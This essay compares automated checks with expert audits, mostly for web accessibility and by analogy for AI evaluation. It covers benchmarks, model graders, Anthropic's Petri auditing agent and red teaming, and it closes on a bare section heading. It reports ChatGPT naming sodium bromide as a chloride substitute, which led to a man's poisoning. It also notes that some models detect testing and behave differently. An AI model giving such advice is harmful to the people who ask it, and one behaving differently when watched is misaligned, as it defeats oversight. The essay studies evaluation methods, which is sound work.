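# How much automated checking of AI systems catches compared with expert human auditing

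## What do automated checks and expert auditors do, and when is a failure caught?

Developers, regulators and outside researchers test AI systems for failures in two broad ways. In automated checking, programs feed inputs to the system and score its outputs. In an expert audit, skilled people choose what to examine and judge what they find. Automated checks are cheap enough to run on every new version of a system, while experts are slow and scarce. But automated checks find only some of the failures that matter, and for AI systems it is hard to determine what share they find.

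Web accessibility, the practice of making websites usable by people with disabilities, also relies on both automated checks and expert auditors, and researchers have been comparing the two there for longer. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes the international standard, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), whose testable requirements are called success criteria. Programs called scanners apply fixed rules to a web page and report accessibility failures. Experts audit the same pages by hand, so researchers can compare the two lists of failures.

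### A missing description and a bad answer

A screen reader reads a web page aloud to a blind person. A picture has no words to read out, so whoever builds the page has to attach some, usually in a part of the code named "alt". Success criterion 1.1.1 requires text that serves "the equivalent purpose" to the picture (W3C, *Understanding SC 1.1.1 Non-text Content (Level A)*).

If the builder forgets to add alt text, a scanner can easily catch the omission without anyone looking at the picture, using a rule such as W3C's *Image has non-empty accessible name*. Under this rule, every image on the page that isn't hidden must either have an accessible name (the text that the browser hands to a screen reader) or be marked as decorative. An image with no alt text and no such mark fails. So does an image whose alt text is a single space, because browsers trim the space away. One failure is enough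 to show that the page does not meet the criterion.

A pass is much less informative than a failure. When every image passes, the official outcome is that the criterion "needs further testing", and a test case in the companion rule, W3C's *Image accessible name is descriptive*, shows why. In it, W3C's logo has the alt text "ERCIM logo", which names a different organisation. The image satisfies the non-empty rule because it has text, but a blind visitor gets wrong information. To catch the error, somebody has to compare the text with the image. Often they also have to know the image's purpose on the page. For example, W3C says the same image of the world should have the text "International Travel" as a link on a travel site and "International Campuses" as a link on a university's site.

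A meaningful chart can also get past both rules if a builder marks it as decoration. The non-empty rule passes any image with that mark, and the companion rule covers only images that have some text. An expert who opens the page and looks at the chart will probably notice the mistake in seconds.

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department believing that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him and wanted to cut chloride from his diet. After consulting OpenAI's ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. This gave him bromism, or bromide poisoning, and he spent three weeks in hospital with hallucinations and paranoia that faded as the bromide left his body.

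The doctors never saw his chat log, so nobody knows exactly what he read. But when they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide. The answer also included a statement that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

Before a program could look for that answer, someone would have to write a test question about replacing chloride, which takes some foresight. The program would then need something to check for. It could search the answer for the word "bromide", but an answer that warned against eating bromide would also contain the word. It could search for advice to see a doctor, which OpenAI wants its products to give. *Diagnostic dilemma* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Live Science the company was working to train its products to prompt users to seek professional advice. But a chatbot can attach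 that advice to a dangerous suggestion without making the suggestion much safer.

A physician reading the same answer would start by considering who was asking. Bromide is reasonable to mention to someone who wants a cleaning product, but terrible to mention to someone who wants something to eat. The physician would naturally type "it's for my diet" next and check the response. Eichenberger and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that a medical expert would have mentioned sodium bromide to a patient looking for a salt substitute.

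The scanner can check every image because the images are already in the page, but the bromide answer did not exist until somebody typed the question.

### Three grades of automation

"Automated" covers methods that leave very different amounts of work to people.

The simplest is a list of fixed rules or fixed test cases. Scanner rules belong here. On the AI side the usual form is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, which lets people compare one system with another. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, used a tiny set of fixed prompts in a pilot evaluation of chatbots. For a meal planner, the prompts included requests for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs that would suit a nut allergy or a coeliac patient. (People scored the answers in that pilot, so only the asking was automatic.)

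Fully automatic testing also needs a grader, a program or AI model that decides whether an output is a success or a failure. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes graders written in ordinary code. One might search for a string, while another might check an airline's database to see whether a reservation exists, regardless of what the booking agent told the customer. Code-based graders are fast and give the same verdict every time, but they are brittle. An Anthropic researcher found one that had marked 96.12 wrong because it expected 96.124991 and some further digits. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance, NIST acknowledges that such evaluations cannot meet every objective and recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

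A language model can also grade free-text answers. People write a rubric, which for the bromide case might ask "Does the answer warn against eating the substance, or ask what it is for?", and the model applies it to each answer. Unlike a word search, a model can usually distinguish a warning from a recommendation. Anthropic notes that verdicts can change from run to run, that each one costs more than a code check, and that people have to calibrate the model against human graders before relying on it. Anthropic also advises giving the model an option such as "Unknown" so that it does not invent a verdict. Web accessibility testing has begun to use AI too. The University of Wisconsin–Madison describes AI-assisted tools as promising for barriers that scanners used to struggle with, but cautions that they still rely on inference.

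A model grader can't make up for missing questions, though. If no one wrote a prompt about chloride, even the best grader will have no answer about bromide to grade.

An auditing agent is an AI model that probes another model over many steps and reports what it finds. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, is an open-source example, and Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documents a version that the lab develops with a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. A person writes a seed instruction, which is a short description of a situation to explore, or picks one of the more than 170 that come with the tool. An auditor model then plays out the situation with the target, the model under test. According to Anthropic, the auditor can send messages, invent tools for the target and fake their results, or return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. When the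 conversation ends, a judge model scores the transcript against a rubric. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

An auditing agent given a seed like "pose as someone designing their own diet and ask about substitutes" could plausibly come across bromide even if nobody had thought of it, though someone would still have to think of asking about diets.

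### What the expert does differently

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find inputs that make it fail. NIST reserves the term for human testers, but many researchers also apply it to automated attacks, and the broader sense applies here. NIST's pilot is a good example of what human testers add. Its red teamers were given a goal, such as making the meal planner produce a recipe with a prohibited ingredient or withhold food information it should have given, and they chose their own methods.

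Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire, and some of its questions would make no sense put to a list of fixed prompts. Did you have to adapt your strategy, and how? Did harmful outcomes turn up that fell outside the original scenario? An expert who sets out to break a meal planner and finds that it gives dangerous advice about fasting can write that down, even though fasting was on nobody's list. (Another question was whether it was obvious when a violation had occurred, with "rarely" as the answer for the unsure. Recognising a failure isn't trivial for people either.)

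Accessibility experts similarly judge whether a link on a web page makes sense out of context, or whether an error message tells the user what to do next. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, answering such questions requires understanding the user's goals and experiencing the page as that user would. W3C's *Selecting Web Accessibility Evaluation Tools* concludes that tools cannot determine accessibility and can only help people do so.

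An auditing agent also adapts, so it is more like an expert than a scanner is. The main remaining difference is that the expert can change what the audit tests for. The agent works from a seed and a rubric that someone gave it, while a human auditor may decide halfway through that the rubric targets the wrong harm, and say so.

Even expert auditors do not find every failure. Anthropic notes that people who read transcripts by hand get tired, cover the material unevenly and differ in what they flag.

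### Recall and precision

Comparing checks requires counting. Suppose a website or an AI system has 100 real failures, and a tool reports 50 items, 40 of which are real failures.

If an AI system has 100 real failures and a tool makes 50 reports, of which 40 are real failures, the tool has missed 60 failures and raised 10 false alarms. Its recall, the share of real failures it found, is 40%. Its precision, the share of its reports that are real, is 80%.

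Precision and recall are each easy to inflate alone. A scanner that flagged every image on every page would have perfect recall for image failures but awful precision. If it correctly reported a single failure and nothing else, it would have 100% precision but, in this example, 1% recall. Even careful rules can produce false alarms. W3C warns that some images can fail its non-empty rule in one browser while presenting no barrier to people using other software.

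Recall is also harder to measure than precision. Measuring precision only requires checking the tool's 50 reports, while measuring recall requires a list of all 100 failures, including the 60 the tool missed. This list is called the reference set. An expert audit can supply a decent one for a web page, but it is much less clear who could supply one for an AI system, because people can ask it anything.

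Vendors and researchers sometimes quote a third figure called criteria coverage, which is the share of a standard's requirements that a tool has any test for. It can be higher or lower than recall. A scanner with the non-empty rule counts as covering criterion 1.1.1 even though it passes the logo with the wrong name. Conversely, a tool with tests for only 10 of 50 criteria has 20% coverage, but if 70 of a site's 100 failures fall under those 10 criteria and the tool finds 60 of them, its recall is 60%.

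### Four places to lose a failure

Recall is one number for a whole test, and it gives no hint of where the misses happened. It helps to follow a single failure through. Before anyone can act on it, four things have to go right:

1. The failure is in scope. The test covers that type of harm, which is to say the harm belongs to the test's threat model, the list of harms, attackers and settings that its makers built it to cover.
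2. Something in the test triggers it.
3. The grader, human or machine, recognises it as a failure.
4. The finding reaches the report.

This split is only a way to organize the comparisons that follow. It is not a published model, and other ways of dividing the process would also work.

The logo with the wrong name is missed at recognition, because the scanner processes the image and passes it. An image inside a closed menu is missed at the trigger, because the non-empty rule skips hidden images and the menu stays closed until somebody clicks on it. The bromide answer can be missed at any stage. Nobody may have listed home-made diets as a risk. The test may include the right question but the chatbot may happen to answer it well, since outputs vary between runs. If a bad answer comes up one time in four, three independent tries will all miss it with probability 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about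 42%. The grader may count "context matters" as a warning. Or the grader may flag the answer correctly, but the flag may then go unnoticed in an average score over a thousand other answers.

Now give each step a rate. The rates here are invented, and none of them looks disastrous:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.25

Of 100 failures, 80 are in scope. The test triggers 40 of those, the grader recognises 28, and about 25 reach the report. The check therefore misses about three-quarters of the failures, even though the grader recognises 70% of those triggered and most of the ones it recognises are reported.

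The same arithmetic gives an idea of which improvements would raise recall most. With the other rates unchanged, a perfect grader would raise recall from 25% to 36%, while triggering every in-scope failure would raise it to 50%. If a type of harm is out of scope for a fixed test, its first rate is zero, so improving the later rates can't raise recall for that harm.

Multiplying the rates gives an exact result, even if the steps are not independent, as long as each rate is a share of the failures that made it through the previous step. People rarely have such rates. They are more likely to have a grader's score from one set of examples and a trigger rate from another. If the grader was scored on blatant failures but the test mostly turns up subtle ones, the product will overstate the share of failures the test catches.

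The formula does not include precision, but precision affects the last step, because a reader who has gone through a hundred false alarms starts to skim and dismisses real findings along with the false ones.

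## How much of what experts find do web accessibility scanners find?

Published figures for scanner recall range from about 4% to 57%. Some of that spread comes from differences between scanners, but more of it comes from differences in the reference sets and in how people count failures. For example, the same fault on forty links can count as forty failures or one.

Researchers get a reference set either by planting failures in a page, so that they know the full list, or by asking experts to audit existing pages.

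### Pages with planted failures

In 2017 the accessibility team at the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) built what it called the world's least accessible web page. *What we found when we tested tools on the world's least-accessible webpage* describes 143 planted failures in 19 categories. Some were easy for a program to detect, such as images with no alt attribute and links with no text. The team expected tools to miss others, such as flashing content without a warning. It then ran ten scanners on the page.

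The best of the ten scanners, Tenon, found 37% of the failures, counting both error messages and warnings. Google Developer Tools found 17%. Some scanners also prompt a person to inspect something by hand, and if those prompts count as finds, Asqatasun did best with 41%. The scanners found partly different failures, so all ten together found 71%. No scanner found the other 42 failures (29%), which included long passages in italics, tables with empty cells and links that differed from other text only in colour.

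GDS later added tools to the test. Its results page, *How do automated accessibility checkers compare?*, last updated in April 2018, covers 142 barriers and 13 tools. The tools fully detected between 13% (Nu Html Checker) and 40% (SortSite) of the barriers. A second column adds "potential barriers", where a tool prompts a person to check something, such as whether the alt text is accurate. Counting these prompts nearly doubles some tools' scores. The Functional Accessibility Evaluator goes from 28% to 50%, the highest score in the table, while SortSite stays at 40%. It's debatable whether a prompt counts as finding a barrier, because a person still has to make the judgement.

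Part of the difference between the two sets of results comes from corrections. Smith (2017), of the accessibility organisation WebAIM, wrote on its mailing list that GDS had overlooked or misrecorded at least eight items that WAVE, WebAIM's scanner, readily flags. Eight of the 143 failures would change WAVE's score by more than five percentage points. Duran (2017), who worked on the test at GDS, replied that the team had updated WAVE's results.

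Smith's broader complaint was that many of the planted barriers have little or no effect on users, so the test favours whichever tool flags the most. Duran answered that most of the barriers came from problems the team kept seeing in government services. In the comments under the original post, Wilco Fiers, who was helping to lead W3C's work on standard testing rules, called the page completely unrealistic and said tools aren't designed for pages like it. Anika Henke, replying for the project, said that isolated faults are easier to test reliably, but agreed that most of the test pages lacked context, which might change how some tools behave.

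Another commenter, Steve Green, thought the page was too easy for the scanners. It had no date pickers, carousels or scripted replacements for ordinary form controls, which is where Green found most serious failures. So the critics agree that the page is unrealistic but disagree about whether it understates or overstates how much scanners catch. Planted failures are good evidence of which kinds of fault a scanner can detect, but much weaker evidence of the share it would detect on an ordinary site, because the people who plant them decide how common each kind is.

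A later test shows how much that decision matters. In 2023 the testing company Evinced hired an auditing firm, Equal Entry, to build a more realistic test site. Equal Entry's *A Comparison of Automated Testing Tools for Digital Accessibility* describes a 31-page online shop where visitors could search for a product, register and pay. Equal Entry removed the existing defects from a standard shop template, then planted 104 of its own, including at least one for each of the 47 success criteria that apply to a shop.

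Six well-known scanners found between 4 and 11 of the 104 real failures, or 3.8% to 10.6%. Their false alarms varied far more. The scanner with the best recall found 11 failures and raised 2 false alarms, for a precision of 85%. The scanner with the worst recall found 4 and raised 474, for a precision below 1%. Some of the 474 may be one mistake repeated, since scanners often flag a fault in a shared template once for every page that uses it. Four of the six reported more false alarms than real failures. Equal Entry withheld the scanners' names because most of their licences forbid published benchmarks. By agreement with Evinced, it left Evinced's tools out of the test.

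The 10.6% figure is not a reliable estimate of a good scanner's normal recall. Equal Entry chose defects of the kind that its auditors commonly find by hand, which skews the list towards things scanners miss. It also planted each defect exactly once in its shop, so a defect that usually occurs fifty times on a site counted the same as one that hardly ever occurs. On a real site, pale grey text might appear on every page, and a scanner would catch nearly all of it.

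### Pages that experts audited

*Benchmarking web accessibility evaluation tools* (Vigo, Brown and Conway, 2013) compared six tools with expert evaluators. According to a later summary by Vigo and colleagues, three experts examined nine pages from three Australian websites. The tools found between 14% and 38% of the violations, and none had tests for more than half of the success criteria. Some of the tools that found a larger share of the violations were also less precise, with only 66% to 71% of the violations they reported being real.

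Groves, who has built testing tools, objected in *Measuring the harm of flawed academic papers* that the study's experts followed no set method and that some used automated tools, including WAVE, during their supposedly manual evaluation. The study conceded that experts also make mistakes and called its total number of violations an estimate, which Groves thought ruled out using that total as a benchmark. The study also omitted the versions and settings of the six tools it tested. By Groves's account, three of them did not test the page that visitors get, which the browser assembles after running the page's scripts.

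These objections are reasonable, and they make it hard to say exactly what the 38% is a percentage of. The last one might explain some of the low scores, but not all of them, because none of the other three tools scored above 38%. Groves agreed that automated testing is incomplete but thought this too obvious to need a paper. Groves thought the useful part of the data was how widely the tools differed.

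*Comparing Manual and Free Automated WCAG Reviews* (Roselli, 2023) covers a single page, the home page of a site aimed at web developers, and lists every finding so that readers can dispute them. Roselli found 37 distinct failures under 18 criteria by hand. Four free scanners found 0, 2, 3 and 5 failures, and a colleague who ran a fifth scanner on the page a few days later got 4. One of the 5 failures reported by the Roselli scan with the most findings fell under a criterion that Roselli thought the page met. Roselli rated two of the manual findings critical, meaning that they left some users unable to complete the task, and no scanner reported either of them.

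Roselli worked without a reviewer and said he may have been overzealous. But even if a reviewer had removed a third of the issues on his list, the best scanner would have found only about a fifth of the rest.

Roselli's way of counting matters more. The page had 28 links with the same structural fault, which Roselli counted as one failure. The three scanners that caught it would have scored much higher if Roselli had counted each faulty link separately.

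### Counting issues instead of criteria

The best-known high figure comes from counting that way. Deque makes axe-core, a free rule library that many other testing tools use, and sells products built around it. *The Automated Accessibility Coverage Report* pools more than 2,000 Deque audits, covering over 13,000 pages or page states. In each audit, both automated tests and human testers looked for failures. The report includes only the first audit of each page, so that repairs made after an earlier audit would not distort the mix of failures.

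The automated tests found issues under 16 of the 50 success criteria (32%), but on the same pages they found 169,242 of the 294,958 individual issues (57.38%). The second figure is much higher because five criteria account for over 78% of all the issues, and scanners do well on most of those five. The largest is contrast between text and background, with 88,714 issues, and the automated tests found 83% of them.

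A percentage that depends on a few large categories can move a long way when one of them drops out, and one of them has. The Parsing criterion required pages to have correctly formed code. W3C has since dropped it from WCAG, because browsers now cope with such errors by themselves. Parsing contributed 34,488 issues to Deque's total, and automated tests found 90% of them. Subtracting whole categories from Deque's published counts gives these results:

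| Issues included | Found by automated tests | All issues | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 criteria | 169,242 | 294,958 | 57.4% |
| Without Parsing | 138,105 | 260,470 | 53.0% |
| Without text contrast | 95,509 | 206,244 | 46.3% |
| Without either | 64,372 | 171,756 | 37.5% |

The 53.0% is the fairest update of Deque's figure, since nobody needs to fix Parsing failures any more. The two rows without contrast are relevant to sites whose designers have already fixed their colours. Such a site will have a mix of failures more like the last row, so its owners should expect a scanner to find perhaps a third of the remaining problems, well below 57%. Audits should still check contrast, because low contrast is a real barrier to people with poor sight.

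*What Does X% of Issues Mean?*, by Roselli, quotes a slide from a 2023 talk by Steve Faulkner that gives a much lower corrected figure for Deque, 31% without Parsing. Deque's counts don't support that. The 31% may come from an unweighted average of the percentages in the rows of Deque's main table, which does equal 31%. That average gives the 2,173 issues about a page's declared language as much influence as the 88,714 about contrast.

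Deque's case for counting issues is about work. If a form has ten fields without labels, that is one failed criterion, but a developer has to fix ten fields. A manager who wants to know how much of the repair list a scanner can produce should therefore count the items on the list. Deque also took some care not to inflate the result. It counted a fault in a shared header once, however many pages used the header, and left out anything its tools could not report with certainty. (That second rule protects precision. Roselli, in *Automated WCAG Testing Is Grrreat!*, responds to vendors who boast of having no false positives by asking about the false negatives.)

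The 57% is therefore defensible as a measure of workload, but it is a weaker measure of whether people can use a site. Deque recommends dealing with issues in order of severity, yet the percentage gives a low-contrast caption the same weight as a payment button that keyboard users cannot press. The comparison also depends on how Deque's testers recorded faults. If a tester writes up one example of a fault where a scanner would have logged every instance, the scanner's share rises even though it found nothing more. Many people who hear the figure will also misunderstand it. In an informal poll by Roselli with 206 responses, 43% took "issues" in such a claim to mean success criteria, and 38% took it to mean the tool's own list of checks.

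### What the scanners miss

In Deque's table, automated tests found 68% of the issues under criterion 1.1.1, which covers alt text, and human testers found the other 7,687. Scanners can detect missing alt text and some obviously bad alt text. When WebAIM (2025) scanned a million home pages, 13.4% of the images with alt text had something like "image", "blank" or a file name, or repeated the words next to them. A program can look for all of those, but it misses a plausible but wrong description, like "ERCIM logo".

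Page titles show the same problem more clearly. Nearly every page has a title, so checking that one exists catches little, and automated tests found only 11% of the title issues in Deque's data. On the page Roselli audited, the title simply repeated the site's address, and no scanner reported it.

Focus order is even harder for scanners to check. People who can't use a mouse often press the Tab key to move from one link or button to the next. The item that will respond to the next keypress has the "focus", which should move in an order that makes sense. Deque's testers recorded 9,553 failures of this kind, and the automated tests found none. A program can read the order of the links from the code, but to judge whether that order makes sense, it needs some idea of what the page is for. Some problems also appear only after the visitor does something. One of Roselli's two critical failures appeared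 when the menu was open in a narrow window. Pressing Tab could move the focus out of the menu and onto links hidden behind it.

The Keyboard criterion requires everything on a page to work without a mouse. Automated tests found 234 of the 9,412 failures of this criterion, or 2.5%. A button built from generic page elements can look right and respond to clicks but ignore the Enter key. The straightforward way to find out is to press the key, but most scanners examine the page without pressing anything. *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps* explains that the UK's public sector monitoring team tabs through pages by hand for this reason.

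These two criteria and Focus Visible (whether people can see where the focus is) together make up 9% of the issues in Deque's data but 21% of the issues that automated tests missed.

Scanners do best on contrast, but they miss some failures there too. Roselli found white text on top of a video, with a contrast of 1.2 to 1 against even the darkest part of the picture behind it. WCAG requires 4.5 to 1 for text of ordinary size, but none of the scanners reported a failure. A scanner needs both colours to compare them, and the background colour was in the video, which a rule that reads the page's code doesn't cover. An older version of axe did flag the contrast of eight pieces of text on the page for human review.

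### Agents that operate the page

Scanners miss some of these failures because they lack judgement, and others because they don't interact with the page. Language models can help with the first kind. In *AccessGuru*, Fathallah, Hernández and Staab (2025) ran a model-based detector on 16 pages from an earlier dataset that had listed no failures of meaning, and it reported 104. This count of reports doesn't measure recall or precision, but it suggests how much a reference set can leave out when nobody looks for a type of failure.

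Few researchers had tried the second kind with language models until recently. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (Aljedaani and Mollik, 2026) reviewed the research published up to November 2025 and found that most of it dealt with text and other things a model can read directly from a page. Only three studies used agents.

In *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing*, Mishra, Karthik and colleagues (2026) built 40 agents and gave each a single success criterion. Each agent gets written instructions for its criterion, along with browser tools for reading the page's code, taking screenshots, measuring contrast, clicking, pressing keys and running axe-core. The agent that looks for keyboard traps (places that a keyboard user can get into but not out of) starts by activating tabs and dropdown menus and recording where the focus goes, then investigates anything suspicious.

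Mishra and colleagues used expert audits commissioned by the Library Accessibility Alliance as their reference set. The audits covered scholarly websites. From these sites, they took 24 saved pages across 11 platforms and scored 250 page-criterion pairs. The experts had reported a failure in 78 of those pairs.

The agents flagged 67 of those 78, a recall of 86%. Axe-core by itself flagged 28, or 36%. To test how much can be found without interacting with the page, a third method gave a vision-language model only a screenshot and the browser's description of the page. The model flagged 52, or 67%. On the Keyboard criterion, the agents found 7 of 8 failures, while axe-core and the non-interactive model found none. The agents also found both keyboard traps, which the other two methods missed. On focus order, the agents found 6 of 7 failures, the model found 4 and axe-core found none. Many focus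 order problems are therefore visible without pressing Tab.

But the agents were less precise than axe-core. Of their 120 reports, 53 had no match in the expert audits, which puts their precision at 56%, against 90% for axe-core. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the audit reports list the problems the experts found and do not certify that everything else was fine. Mishra and colleagues reviewed the 53 and marked 27 as possible real failures that the experts had not listed. If all 27 are real, precision rises to 78% and recall to 90%. But the reviewers had built the agents themselves, and they worked from logs and screenshots without opening the saved pages.

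Other reports are likely to be mistakes. For instance, a selected radio button can correctly keep the focus when someone presses certain keys, but a program that records only where the focus went may report this as a keyboard trap.

The 86% also comes from generous scoring. An agent gets credit for flagging the right criterion on the right page, even if it found a different fault from the one the expert reported. On a page from the textbook publisher OpenStax, axe-core's checks found nothing wrong with the images. The agent then looked at the images in context and decided that some of those marked as decoration carried information. The experts had also reported an image failure on that page, so the agent scored a hit, but nobody has confirmed that it was the same image.

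Experts reported failures on only 15 of the 40 criteria, so the agents' recall on the other 25 is unknown. Eleven criteria at the usual legal standard had no agent, including Focus Visible, which accounts for 7,312 issues in Deque's data. Mishra and colleagues had also used 19 of the 24 pages while debugging their agents. On the other five pages, the agents found 14 of 15 failures, which is only slightly reassuring because the sample is so small.

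### Is there a ceiling?

People who work in accessibility often quote a single figure for how much automation can find. The Department for Education's *Accessibility tools and testing*, which advises teams building UK government services, puts it at around 30% to 40% of issues. On a related page, *Testing by different access needs*, an editor has left a note, still there, asking where that figure comes from and whether it is still appropriate to use. HTTP Archive (2025), a yearly survey of the web, cites the GDS comparison as evidence that popular tools all detect less than half of accessibility errors, although GDS last updated the results seven years earlier.

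Axe appears in all but one of the comparisons above, usually by name, so its scores show how little a single figure means:

| Comparison | What counted as one failure | Share that axe found |
|---|---|---|
| GDS results page, 2018 | One of 142 planted barriers | 29% |
| Equal Entry, 2023 | One of 104 planted defects, each occurring once | Between 3.8% and 10.6% (anonymised) |
| Roselli, 2023 | One of 37 distinct faults on a single page | 5% |
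| Deque | Each instance of a fault, across 13,000 pages | 57% |
| Mishra and colleagues, 2026 | One of 78 pairs of a page and a failed criterion | 36% |

Axe changed over those years, but surely not enough to take its share from 29% to 5% and back up to 36%. Most of that variation came from differences in the reference sets and counting rules. The claim that scanners find 30% to 40% fairly describes the middle of the table but predicts poorly for any particular site.

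The agents also undermine the idea of a ceiling by finding keyboard failures, which for years people could reasonably say were beyond automated testing. That limit applied to scanners that press no keys, which find almost none of these failures. Once a program could operate the page, it found seven of the eight that experts had reported. Finding them may not even require a language model, because researchers had already built programs that tab through pages looking for navigation barriers, such as the 2023 system BAGEL.

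The instructions also affect how much an AI agent finds. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, found 60% of the expert-reported failures when Mishra and colleagues gave it a brief request to audit the pages, and 77% when they listed the criteria in the request.

Running the 40 agents on all 250 combinations cost about $64 in model fees, roughly ten times as much as running the model that only looked, but still cheap compared with an expert's time. Catching more failures would also have meant more time spent checking reports. Combining all the reports from the agents and that model would have caught 74 of the 78 failures, or 95%, but it would have produced 137 reports. Someone would have had to check them all to find the 63 with no match in the experts' audits and to see whether the experts had missed anything.

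## Can the same percentage be worked out for an AI system?

Nobody can yet work out what share of a whole AI system's failures a test finds. The scanners' 30% to 40% would be a poor rough guess, because that figure barely generalizes from one website to another, and AI systems differ from websites in ways that affect the calculation.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Accessibility testers work from a published list of requirements. They may disagree about whether a page meets a requirement, but they agree on what the list contains. AI testers have no such list, and according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), their field lacks consensus even on the scope of red teaming and how to assess it. If one team tested a chatbot for dangerous medical advice and another tested it for leaked passwords, both could truthfully report finding most of what they looked for.

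WCAG isn't a complete list of the problems users have either. Brajnik, Vigo and colleagues (2016), in *Group versus Individual Web Accessibility Evaluations*, cite an experiment by Power and colleagues in which the WCAG success criteria covered only about half of the problems blind users ran into. Even a scanner that caught every WCAG violation could have missed the other half.

A web page is also finite, so an expert can check all its images, links and form fields. This is a little idealised, since W3C's *Challenges with Accessibility Guidelines Conformance and Testing* (2020) concerns websites and web applications that are hard to check page by page. Nobody can test every question that people might ask a chatbot, and it isn't clear how to count the failures that testing finds. If a chatbot recommends bromide in response to a thousand wordings of the same question, that could count as one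 failure or a thousand. If it also recommends a poisonous substitute for sugar, that could be a second failure or another instance of not asking what the substitute is for. Roselli could count the faulty links as 1 or as 28, but there is no upper limit on the count for a chatbot.

Attack success rates have the same problem, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats them as comparable only under certain conditions. Testers could avoid the problem by estimating how likely a user is to encounter an undiscovered failure, instead of counting failures. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) does this for software defects.

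An AI system's answers also vary between runs. A chatbot may give a dangerous answer one time in four, whereas an image without alt text lacks it on every visit. Testers therefore have to decide how many times to ask a question and how often the answer must go wrong to count as a failure. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) recommends randomised testing under varied conditions to deal with this. Some models also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, which is rarely a problem with web pages.

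The account of how checks miss failures also applies to AI systems. A failure in any kind of system can be out of scope, untriggered, unrecognised or unreported, because those four steps come from how testing works and have little to do with web pages. Results for AI also depend on the counting rules, probably more than results for web pages do. The percentages for web pages can't be applied to AI, because they depend on the mix of failures, and nobody knows the mix for a chatbot. A claim that automated red teaming finds 40% of a model's failures is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whose list of failures was used.

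### Are experts a sound yardstick?

For websites, the list usually comes from experts, so the quality of the percentage depends on the quality of their audits.

W3C aimed for at least 80% of knowledgeable evaluators to agree on whether a page met a WCAG 2.0 criterion. Brajnik, Yesilada and Harper (2010), in *Testability and validity of WCAG 2.0*, tested this with 22 experts and 27 non-experts, who evaluated four fairly complex pages. About half of the criteria fell short of 80% agreement. The experts missed 32% of the true problems and produced 20% false positives, compared with 49% and 42% for the non-experts.

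A larger group of experts did no better. Brajnik, Yesilada and Harper (2012), in *Is accessibility conformance an elusive property?*, recruited 25 experienced evaluators, whose agreement averaged 70% to 75% and almost never reached 80%. Pooling the findings of two experts who had worked independently gave the best results, but still caught at most 76% of the true problems, with 24% false positives.

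These figures depend on what "true" means. Brajnik and colleagues later explained that the 2012 study treated the rating given by most of its 25 evaluators as correct. If three evaluators noticed a keyboard problem that the other 22 overlooked, the study would not count it as a true problem, and would record a false positive for each of the three. A majority vote can correct for one person's carelessness, but it can't identify a problem that most evaluators miss.

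*The expertise effect on web accessibility evaluation methods* (2011), an earlier study by the same researchers, had a more favorable result. In it, 19 experts and 57 non-experts used a different method, looking for barriers to particular groups, such as blind or mobile users. Three experts together could find all the problems, but it took 14 non-experts to do the same.

In a blog post about the 2012 study, the researchers wrote that experts might agree more if they talked to each other, but they knew of no evidence for it. The 2016 experiment provided some, though with novices. Twenty students audited a page alone, then met in pairs to revise their ratings. One measure of agreement rose by about 10%, but the pairs still missed 35% of the true problems. In the earlier research, the merged lists of two novices who never spoke missed only 22%. Those merged lists were almost as accurate as one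 novice's list, with 54% of reported violations correct compared with 56%. Discussion may therefore produce a more consistent list, but it seems to lose some of the findings that only one person made.

People who judge AI outputs often have less guidance than accessibility experts, who work from written criteria. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented mental health messages, using the same rubric for eight aspects of safety and quality. Their ratings scored between 0.09 and 0.30 on a reliability scale where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies concerning suicide and self-harm.

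Interviews showed that the psychiatrists had coherent but incompatible approaches. One put safety first, another put more weight on keeping the person engaged, and the third on cultural context. Adding evaluators helps when one has overlooked something, such as the keyboard fault, but a fourth psychiatrist wouldn't settle a disagreement about what a good reply is.

*DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models treat disability, shows how much such disagreement can change a result. Pairs of annotators labelled 525 items as harmful or safe and disagreed on 143. Their average kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.31. Of the items they agreed on, they labelled 17.5% harmful. Another rater then judged the disputed items, ruling 57 harmful and 86 safe, which raised the overall rate to 23.6%. The rate would have been about 13% if that rater had ruled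 every disputed item safe, and 40% if they had ruled every one harmful.

Agreement can be much better when the question is narrower. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two people labelled outputs from agents that operate phones, and they agreed 85% of the time even on the 40 borderline cases, with a kappa of 0.75. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), annotators had a background in AI safety and worked from written guidelines. Their average kappa was 0.85 for one type of safety judgement, 0.74 for another and 0.63 for image edits, where they sometimes couldn't infer a harmful purpose from the finished picture. Language models also disagree when used as annotators. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of models gave conflicting safety labels to 10% to 20% of the samples.

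Experts therefore serve fairly well as a standard for failures that a clear rule can settle, but are unreliable for failures that depend on professional judgement. Their scores also suggest a more realistic target than 100%. By the counting method used in 2010, the average expert had a recall of 68%, so a tool with the same recall on the same pages would have matched the average expert.

### Planted faults and borrowed lists

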